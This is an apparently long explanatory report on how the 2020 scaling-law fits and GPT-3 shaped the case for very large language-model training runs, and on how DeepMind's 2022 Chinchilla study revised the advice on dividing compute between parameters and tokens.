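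Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Their paper gives the recommended number of tokens at one petaflop/s-day as 20 billion in one place and 40 billion in another, with a slightly different exponent. That discrepancy moves the crossing from about 11,000 petaflop/s-days to about 107,000.

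They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of their web text. They had little evidence for this beyond the crossing itself, which a wrong exponent in any of the laws would also produce.

The paper describes the crossing as "many orders of magnitude away", which overstates the distance. A standard run of the study's largest model used about 14 petaflop/s-days, and the estimated crossing, at 10⁴, was roughly 700 times more. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced later that year, used about 3,600, which was within the estimate's margin of error. After that, anyone who used the compute law to justify a much larger run was applying it in a range where, by the paper's own estimate, it might already have failed.

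### Loss and usefulness

A lower loss has commercial value only if it makes a model more useful. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether a falling loss leads to better performance on relevant language tasks. They thought the smooth curve might hide sudden changes in what models could do, just as smooth growth in the whole economy gives no indication of the particular technologies behind it. A small fall in loss might bring a valuable new ability or nothing that customers notice, and an investor can't tell which from the fits.

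In December 2026, Kaplan still called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which today's models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Developers made little use of reinforcement learning in language models in 2020, so loss then measured more of what they were paying for.

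An appendix to the 2020 paper lists more technical caveats. The group had not tested methods for reducing overfitting, which might have changed the data law. It was not confident about the critical batch size far outside the range it had measured. It had tuned the learning rate for long runs, but the allocation rule recommended short ones. The group said short runs might do better with a higher rate, which it had not tried.

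### The same form in images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 a larger OpenAI group, including most of the same people, reported that the pattern also held outside language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict images, videos, captioned pictures and answers to mathematics problems piece by piece. The loss again followed a power law in model size and in compute, but the fits now included a constant, E, for the irreducible loss.

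| Data | Irreducible loss, E (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Language | no estimate | 0.048 | 0.73 |

The language row uses the 2020 allocation and results from GPT-3. Even with models that large, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language. The compute exponent in that row comes from a fit without a floor and is not comparable with the others. So nobody could yet tell how much of the remaining loss further spending could remove in language, where the largest investments were about to go.

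Henighan and colleagues interpreted E, the floor of the loss, as the true unpredictability of the data, and the rest, the reducible loss, as the distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, the floor was about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. These models were close to perfect at predicting such images, and the power law for the reducible loss held nearly down to the floor.

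But a fitted floor does not always measure unpredictability. Mathematics problems have exact answers, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero. Yet on problems harder than those in training, the fit against compute gave a floor of 0.14 nats and the fit against model size gave 0.28. Some of that remaining loss probably comes from what models of any size could not learn from the easier problems.

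The best ratio of width to depth varied with the kind of data, and for images and mathematics it was at least ten times smaller than for language. But the group was surprised to find that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute in every domain, with exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. It concluded that, for any kind of data, most of a growing compute budget should go into larger models, and the amount of data should grow only as about the 0.4 power of model size.

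Much of this apparently strong agreement with the 2020 advice may have come from the method. As before, the group left the token tables out of N and trained most models for at least 250,000 steps, so an error in the approach could have appeared in every domain. Henighan and colleagues warned that they had never trained a model in the range where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

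They also found the contradiction between the compute and data laws again, in small images, and suggested that it arises because larger models learn more from a single pass over the data. Eventually one pass is enough to extract almost everything, and a bigger model then brings little unless it also gets more data. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve. The author of a blog post about the paper, *the scaling inconsistency*, expected developers to start putting more of their extra compute into data soon after GPT-3. They did, though mainly because of DeepMind's new measurements. The post also suggested that training on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3, because little more text was available. That was too pessimistic, and within two years DeepMind was training on more than a trillion tokens.

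Henighan and colleagues also found some evidence that a lower loss is useful. They took models trained to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to name the object in a picture, using the standard ImageNet collection. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and the error rate fell as a power law in model size. It kept falling even for models above about 10 million parameters, whose loss on predicting images had nearly levelled off, so for this task at least, the last small reductions in loss were still useful.

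## How the fits became a case for very large training runs, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, four months after publishing its scaling laws, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It was about ten times larger than any earlier language model, except for "sparse" models, which use only part of their network for each token. All ten people who wrote the January paper also worked on GPT-3. The model became the first large test of their curves outside the range they had measured.

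### GPT-3 as a test of the trend

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That is about 260 times the compute of a standard run of the largest model in the January study, and a little over a third of the compute at which the January equations contradict each other.

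Brown and colleagues hypothesized that loss would keep falling along a power law as models grew, as the January paper implied. They also thought it plausible that larger models would be much better at in-context learning, in which a model does a task using instructions, and usually some solved examples, in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. If this worked well, one model could do many jobs without anyone having to collect thousands of labelled examples for each.

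The loss stayed very close to the forecast over two more orders of magnitude in compute, and the group saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". This was good evidence for the curve but not for the advice on how to divide a budget between model size and training text. All eight models trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them could not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better.

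The loss curve did not predict in-context learning, the ability that interested most people in GPT-3. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 had answered 4% correctly without special training. GPT-3 answered 15% with no examples in the prompt and 30% with several dozen. On TriviaQA, another quiz set, it reached 71%, beating systems trained specially for the task. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one statement follows from another.

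Arithmetic improved even more unevenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 80%. The loss fell smoothly over the same range, and nobody could have predicted the change from it. It is hard to tell how sudden the change was, because OpenAI trained no models between the last two sizes.

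Brown and colleagues also found that a software bug had left some test questions in the training text. They could not afford to retrain the model, so they estimated the effect on each test.

### The argument in four premises

Someone deciding whether to pay for a much larger run had to believe four things, and the January fits addressed only the first two.

| Premise | What the January fits offered | What GPT-3 added |
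|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss will stay on the curve at the larger budget | A power law over about eight orders of magnitude in compute | The curve held for about two more |
| 2. The developer knows the best way to divide that budget | A rule that puts most new compute into model size | No test, since all the models used the same number of tokens |
| 3. Lower loss will bring useful abilities | An open question | Better scores on most benchmarks, and much better in-context learning |
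| 4. Those abilities will repay the cost | Nothing | A product with few paying uses |

Some mistaken premises can cost a developer far more than others. If the rule for dividing the budget is wrong, the developer pays too much but still gets a better model than before. The developer loses most of the money if the new abilities turn out to be worth little, even if the forecast of the model's loss was accurate.

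Some people tried to predict usefulness from loss by extrapolating a second time. The blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models to project how larger ones would do. It noted that such projections could not be read directly off OpenAI's loss curves. They needed their own trend lines, each based on eight models from a single family.

OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-3's abilities would make money. In the 2025 conversation that Sequoia recorded, Altman recalled that OpenAI thought GPT-3 was "kind of cool" but couldn't work out what to do with it. It also needed far more money to build GPT-4, and Altman thought models costing a billion dollars would be hard to fund as "a pure science experiment". So in about June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an interface for programmers, hoping someone else would find a use for it.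 The only real businesses using it that Altman could remember from that time were a few that sold copywriting. Altman was speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded, but his account suggests OpenAI was still looking for a market when it decided to keep scaling.

### Who made the argument at the time

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) made the fullest early case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train ever larger networks. Gwern reasoned that predicting text gets harder as the easy patterns run out. A model first learns spelling and common phrases. To reduce its loss further, it has to account for who is alive in a story, or for the fact that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Errors of this kind make up a tiny part of the loss, so the last small reductions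 may require the most intelligence.

Gwern admitted that this had never been convincing on its own, because a model might need impossible amounts of text or compute to get that far. Before GPT-3, Gwern had also suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that models much larger than 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss still followed the earlier trend.

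The essay makes a rough forecast from the GPT-3 trend line, 2.57/C^0.048. The formula gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3 (the January law gives 1.76 for the same compute) and about 1.24 for a thousand times the compute. Gwern thought GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3, and asked what another 30% reduction might bring. But 3.3 is in bits, while the forecast's losses are in nats. GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 corresponds to 2.30 nats, so GPT-3's loss was only about a quarter lower.

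Correcting this mistake makes Gwern's case stronger. If a fall in loss of about 25% produced the abilities people admired in GPT-3, another fall of 28% might produce a step at least as large. This assumes that equal percentage falls in loss are equally valuable, for which there was no evidence. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what abilities the lower loss would bring. Gwern put GPT-3's price at about $5 million, so a thousand times the compute would have cost about $5 billion at the same rate.

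Gwern described OpenAI as making a "startup-like bet" that the hypothesis was true. The essay quotes two statements by Sutskever that match this description, neither of which depends on a fitted curve. In summer 2019, before the January paper, Sutskever said that with enough compute and data a neural network "will do amazing things", and compared this to alchemy. Elsewhere, Sutskever said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, and that the field had lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work.

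Dario Amodei co-wrote both the January paper and the GPT-3 paper, then left OpenAI to lead Anthropic. In February 2022 Amodei, Deep Ganguli and Jack Clark wrote the paper on predictability and surprise, with comments from others at Anthropic. They argued that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. The cost and outcome of most speculative research are unknown in advance, they wrote, but with large models "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return".

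This is one of the most direct statements of the argument. Five of its authors were among the ten who wrote the January paper, so they knew the fits well. They also had an interest in the conclusion, because they were running a company that would need a great deal of money to train its own models.

Ganguli and colleagues were careful to say that a developer can calculate the return only "when an economically valuable output can be found to scale smoothly with the loss". They were less careful about how to divide the budget, writing that scaling laws could accurately predict the correct proportions of model size, data and compute. A month later, DeepMind showed that the published proportions were wrong.

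They also tried the calculation on a real product. They used language models of different sizes to predict how people would rate films on a scale of 1 to 5, given each person's earlier ratings. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. They extended the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system.

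That is about 4,600 times the size of GPT-3. Under the January rule for dividing compute, training it would take roughly 100,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $500 billion if GPT-3 cost $5 million. The forecast was therefore a reason not to invest in film recommendations made this way. They noted that a model trained specifically for the task might have given a different answer.

Optimism about scale extended beyond the laboratories' leaders. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had emerged merely from more parameters and text. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One compared training them to running a particle accelerator experiment, because both need many people with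 different skills.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the sceptical blogger nost (2021) looked for the weakest step in the enthusiasts' argument. nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but doubted that an affordable increase in compute would make models noticeably smarter. The useful abilities might depend on the last small part of the loss, which could take vastly more compute to remove.

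According to nost, the enthusiasts' main evidence for this step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, a difference that was hard to measure. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Larger models may also be better at inferring the task from a prompt, so a higher score can exaggerate how much they have improved at the task itself.

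nost predicted that larger language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Later models proved this wrong. But in 2021 it was a fair objection that nobody knew how much ability a given fall in loss would buy, and GPT-3 provided only one large step from which to guess.

### The models that followed

At first, other laboratories did not rush to follow GPT-3. Gwern noted in late October 2020 that five months had passed without anyone announcing a model even a tenth of its size, apart from one that predated it. Gwern doubted that an arms race would start, and thought that DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, had the hardware and the money but did not believe in scaling.

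That was wrong, at least about DeepMind. By November 2020 it had assembled the text for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. About a year after GPT-3's announcement, more models with over 100 billion parameters began to appear. Ganguli and colleagues list models from Huawei, Baidu and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea, and AI21 Labs in Israel, as well as from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia.

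Hoffmann and colleagues give the size of five of the largest models and the amount of text each was trained on. The last two columns follow from these figures and the rule that C is about 6ND.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1,600 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,600 |
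| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,700 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5,800 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 9,900 |

Megatron-Turing had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 10% less text. It also used almost exactly the amount of compute at which the January 2020 equations were expected to fail.

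DeepMind, at least, had more text than it used. It trained Gopher on 12.8% of the roughly 2.35 trillion tokens it had collected. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the usual figure of about 300 billion training tokens to both the January paper and GPT-3's training set-up. The set-up seems to have mattered more, because OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller, and trained it on more text, than its own January formula implied. For GPT-3's compute budget, that formula gives an optimal size of about 310 to 520 billion parameters, depending on the batch size.

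Microsoft and Nvidia, with about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, put more of the increase into model size than the formula recommended. If they had scaled up GPT-3 using the January exponents, they would have trained a model with 364 billion parameters on 393 billion tokens. DeepMind did not vary the amount of text with the compute budget either. It trained all six Gopher models, the smallest of which had 44 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, though this makes the models easier to compare. The same token count across models and companies suggests that developers copied it rather than calculated it.

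The developers gave different reasons for building these models. In *Scaling Language Models*, the paper on Gopher, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) referred to the January power laws and wrote that GPT-3 had realised the "empirically predicted gains to scale", treating the forecast's success as part of the background to their own run. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were "compelled by the impressive qualitative performance improvements" in earlier large models. Their reason was what those models could do rather than a predicted loss.

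Gopher beat the best existing language models on about 81% of the tasks where Rae and colleagues could make a comparison. Scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. A customer who wanted help with mathematics would therefore have learned little from a prediction of the model's average loss.

### What the curves caused

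The fits influenced how OpenAI divided its compute between model size and training data. Brown and colleagues wrote that, because of the January analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". One of their smaller models, with almost 3 billion parameters, took about 50 petaflop/s-days to train, roughly the same compute as the earlier RoBERTa-Large, which had only 355 million parameters. Because the January analysis also found that a model's shape hardly matters, OpenAI could choose the shapes that ran most efficiently on its chips.

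It is harder to show that the fits persuaded OpenAI to spend the money in the first place. Its leaders had believed in scale since 2017, and Microsoft had already invested. But some benchmark results in early 2020 were discouraging. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the largest model had recently raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues quote critics who concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

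At the earlier rate of about 1.5 points per doubling, a tenfold increase in size should have added about 5 points to the LAMBADA score. GPT-3 gained 8 points without examples in the prompt and 18 with them. Anyone who had only the earlier LAMBADA scores might reasonably have stopped at 17 billion parameters. The January 2020 curves gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a larger model would still have a lower loss, which is probably the best evidence that the curves affected the decision to train GPT-3.

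For the other companies, the best-known causal claim comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who wrote that the January paper had led the field to train larger and larger models in the expectation of better performance. Nearly all of these researchers had worked on Gopher, so they knew DeepMind's reasons, but they could only infer its competitors' reasons. A budget memo showing that a company had approved or rejected a run because of a forecast would be stronger evidence, but research papers do not usually include such memos.

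Models were also growing quickly before the fits existed. Brown and colleagues report that the largest grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, a 170-fold increase. Over roughly the next two years, the record rose another 31-fold, to Megatron-Turing. Larger models were harder to build by then, so the slower growth does not mean the fits had no effect.

Price is another explanation. Five million dollars was about 0.5% of what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 took only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Ganguli and colleagues compared the cost of large models with that of the Large Hadron Collider, which cost $5 billion to build. A large technology company could afford a run like GPT-3's just to see what would happen, but it would have a much greater need for a reliable forecast before spending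 a thousand times as much.

Companies had reasons to build large models even if they expected no profit from the models themselves. According to Ganguli and colleagues, a record-breaking model can help a company recruit researchers, sell other services or contribute to national prestige. Megatron-Turing also advertised the main products of the two companies that built it, since Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia makes the chips. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The difference would barely affect performance, but it let AI21 Labs call its model larger than OpenAI's.

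GPT-3 seems to have persuaded more people than the curves did, though its benchmark scores took some time to do so. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper had appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that many people thought it a waste to train such a large model for moderate gains in scores. nost had called it a "disappointing paper". Public interest grew after OpenAI let people try the model. Altman remembered that most of the world still ignored it, but that some start-up founders were excited and people enjoyed talking to it even though it was bad at conversation.

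The wave of similar models came about a year after GPT-3's announcement and sixteen months after the January paper. This timing also points to GPT-3, but a difference of four months can't settle which of the two prompted them, because a company persuaded by the paper's curves would also have needed time to gather text, reserve chips and write software for training across thousands of them.

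## The 2022 revision and the Chinchilla test

By early 2022, developers were training their largest language models on about 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of model size. None of these runs tested whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. On 29 March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published such a test, which found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion and that Gopher, their own laboratory's largest model, was about four times too big for its compute budget. They then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark.

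### The training runs

The group trained more than 400 models, most with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. More than half of the models had over 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also included the token tables in the parameter count N, which the 2020 study had not done. No run in the analysis used up the whole text collection, so they measured performance by the loss on text the model was seeing for the first time.

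Hoffmann and colleagues set the learning rate, or the size of each training step, more carefully than Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, because small steps at the end let the model settle at a lower loss. A run planned for 130 billion tokens still has a high learning rate after 30 billion, so its loss at that point is higher than the final loss of a run planned for 30 billion. Kaplan and colleagues had taken their losses for short training from the middle of long runs. Hoffmann and colleagues instead matched the schedule to the length of each run, so that the rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end.

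The Chinchilla team trained the same model with learning-rate schedules up to five times longer than the run itself. When the schedule overshot the end of the run by more than about 25%, the final loss was clearly worse. A developer therefore has to decide before starting how long to train, because stopping early when the money runs out would sacrifice some performance.

Chance had little effect on the results. The group trained five models with 1.1 billion parameters each on different random samples of the text. Their average loss was 2.488 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

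### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways, partly from the same runs.

In the first, they took a set of model sizes up to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They plotted every run's loss against the compute it had used so far. At each of 1,500 compute budgets, they recorded the model size of the run with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had seen. Power laws fitted to these points, which form the lower envelope of the training curves, gave an exponent of 0.50 for both model size and tokens. All the points came from the last 15% of a run, which is further evidence that the schedule should match the run's length.

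In the second, more direct method, the group fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one. Larger models were trained on fewer tokens so that every run at a given budget used the same amount of compute. At each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a valley. The group fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens. The group repeated the procedure at four budgets on two other datasets and got 0.50 and 0.50 for web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 for computer code, so the result did not depend on one mix of text.

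The third method fitted the formula L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ to the final losses of all the runs, using a measure of error that gives outliers little weight. In practice this gave the larger runs more influence, because the formula described the small ones less well. The resulting exponents for the best allocation were 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for tokens.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Best model size for Gopher's budget |
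|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Valleys at nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| The 2020 advice | 0.73 | 0.27 | |

The three methods give results much closer to one another than to the 2020 advice. But they share a model design, a training set-up and many of the runs, so a flaw in any of these could have affected all three.

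The group also compared the two rules directly at a small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters and the new one gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Deriving the best split from the formula

As section 1 explained, the loss for a fixed budget is lowest when αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N, and then for D, gives

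N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The constants A and B affect only G, so they change the ratio of tokens to parameters but not how fast either should grow.

The fit that Hoffmann and colleagues published was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, these numbers give a best size of about 32 billion parameters. The group projected 40 billion from the same fit, and the difference comes from rounding the exponents to two decimals. At budgets this large, a change in the third decimal of an exponent can change the recommended size by billions of parameters.

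The floor of 1.69 nats estimates how unpredictable the text itself is, which OpenAI's 2020 fits could not measure for language. It is close to the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had guessed from the point where their equations crossed. But the two groups used different text and different vocabularies, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Applying the formula to the two large models shows where Gopher's remaining loss came from:

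| Model | Floor | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited training text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Making Gopher larger would have improved it little. According to the fitted formula, adding 1% to its training text would have lowered the loss about four times as much as adding 1% to its parameters. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have reached only about 1.94 nats, roughly what the formula predicts for Chinchilla. These figures depend on the published fit, which the research group Epoch AI re-examined in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* and judged poor. The comparison between adding text and adding parameters is more reliable than the exact losses.

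Hoffmann and colleagues expected from theory that the exponents for both model size and data would be around 0.5, but the measured values were well below this. They suggested that future models and training methods should try to raise them. With larger exponents, every later increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by a larger percentage. That would be worth more to a developer in the long run than a one-off saving, but they gave no method for doing this.

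### Twenty tokens per parameter

If the best number of parameters, N, and the best number of training tokens, D, both grow as the square root of compute, the ratio between them stays the same at every budget. The first method's projections give 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 400 million parameters, 21 for 175 billion, and 22 for 10 trillion. Practitioners remember this as the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

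The rule makes it easy to plan a run. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's figures.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that a constant ratio of tokens to parameters depends on α and β being nearly equal. From the equations above, this ratio, D/N, grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), and the exponent is zero only when α equals β. With the third method's published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the best ratio rises from 23 tokens per parameter at 400 million parameters to about 60 at 67 billion and more than 140 at 10 trillion. The 20-to-1 rule therefore summarises the results of the first two methods but conflicts with the third, especially for large models.

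Later estimates also differ more about the ratio of tokens to parameters than about whether the two should grow equally. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits DeepMind's runs and gets exponents of 0.51 and 0.49, but about 36 tokens per parameter. Such refits rely on 245 points that other researchers read off the published charts, because, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, DeepMind never released the results of the fixed-budget runs.

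### What ten times the compute buys

The two rules hardly differ for small models but diverge as the compute budget grows. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is close to optimal under both. The table scales that model up under each rule, using the exponents 0.73 and 0.27 for 2020 and 0.50 and 0.50 for 2022. The losses come from the published 2022 formula.

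| Compute | 2020 rule: parameters and tokens | Loss | 2022 rule: parameters and tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.58 | 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.58 |
| 10 times | 5.4 billion, 37 billion | 2.34 | 3.2 billion, 63 billion | 2.32 |
| 100 times | 29 billion, 69 billion | 2.18 | 10 billion, 200 billion | 2.13 |
| 4,800 times (Gopher's budget) | 490 billion, 200 billion | 2.02 | 69 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

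The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.24 nats under the 2020 rule and 0.26 under the 2022 rule. A developer who followed the 2020 rule would therefore have got about nine tenths of the available improvement and had little reason to suspect a mistake. At Gopher's compute budget, the gap in loss between the two rules is about 0.08 nats, and a model sized by the 2020 rule would be seven times too large.

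Models built under the 2020 rule also take more compute to run. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so after that first tenfold increase, the 2020 rule's model needs about 70% more compute per token than the 2022 rule's. At Gopher's budget, it needs seven times as much.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion, partly because of how much text they had and partly because that size ran efficiently on their hardware. They trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

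Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same number as Gopher, but is half as wide. Since the parameter count grows with the square of the width, it has about a quarter as many parameters. It was trained on more than four times as much text, in batches half the size, so it needed about nine times as many training steps. Under the 2020 rule, the number of steps, which must happen one after another, would hardly grow with the computing budget. That advantage was smaller under the new rule, though each of Chinchilla's steps took far less computation than Gopher's.

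The study treats the two budgets as equal, but by the rule C = 6ND, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³, so Chinchilla used 17% more. According to the fitted formula, that would lower the loss by only about 0.006 nats, a tenth of the predicted gap between the models, so the extra compute can't explain much of the result.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
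| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension, high school) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples in the prompt) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions, no examples) | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

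Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of books, papers, code and web text. Megatron-Turing was more than seven times larger than Chinchilla and had used about 45% more compute, but Chinchilla scored higher on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores, and 0.2 points lower on the fourth.

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four:

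| Subject | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Econometrics | 38.6% | 43.0% |
| Moral scenarios | 36.5% | 40.2% |
| Formal logic | 33.3% | 35.7% |

Guessing would score 25%, so neither model was good at any of these, and small differences between their scores mean little. Chinchilla was also worse than Gopher on four of the BIG-bench tasks. It scored 66% against Gopher's 83% at recognising dark humour, and 48% against 64% on "crash blossoms", headlines that are easy to misread. The gaps were smaller on the other two, mathematical induction and judging logical arguments. Several of the eight tasks involve formal reasoning, where Rae and colleagues had already found that Gopher gained least from its size. Neither more parameters nor more text reliably improved performance in these areas.

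The comparison gave investors evidence, which the loss curves had not, that small reductions in loss could bring sizeable gains on tests of knowledge and reading, even when the better model was smaller. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.06 nats, or 3%, lower than Gopher's, yet its average score was 8 points higher on MMLU and 11 points higher on BIG-bench. Customers benefited too, because a model a quarter of the size needs less memory and costs much less to run.

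### Ahead of the forecasters

Chinchilla's MMLU score also surprised forecasters. In a 2021 contest, 73 forecasters predicted that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure more than a year early. Steinhardt (2022), whose research group had set up the contest, found in *AI forecasting one year in* that the June 2022 result, about 68%, was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that the contest's software had limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made the miss look worse.

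Gopher's score of 60.0% had already passed the forecast for June 2022, so Chinchilla was responsible for only part of the surprise. But Gopher had not reached the forecast for 2023, and Chinchilla did so with almost no extra compute. A forecaster who knew exactly how much the laboratories would spend would still have missed this unless they also knew that the laboratories were dividing the budget badly. The forecasts remained too low afterwards. By June 2023 the best score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

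### How much the test can prove

Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two comparable runs at that scale, and the group trained nothing between them and the small models. The largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the prediction for Chinchilla extrapolated the trend to about 190 times as much compute. Chinchilla's success is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but weak evidence about the best size. The fitted formula gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters, yet it puts the loss at that size within a hundredth of a nat of Chinchilla's. Because loss changes so little near the best size, a single run there could not show whether 20 tokens per parameter was better than 40 or 60.

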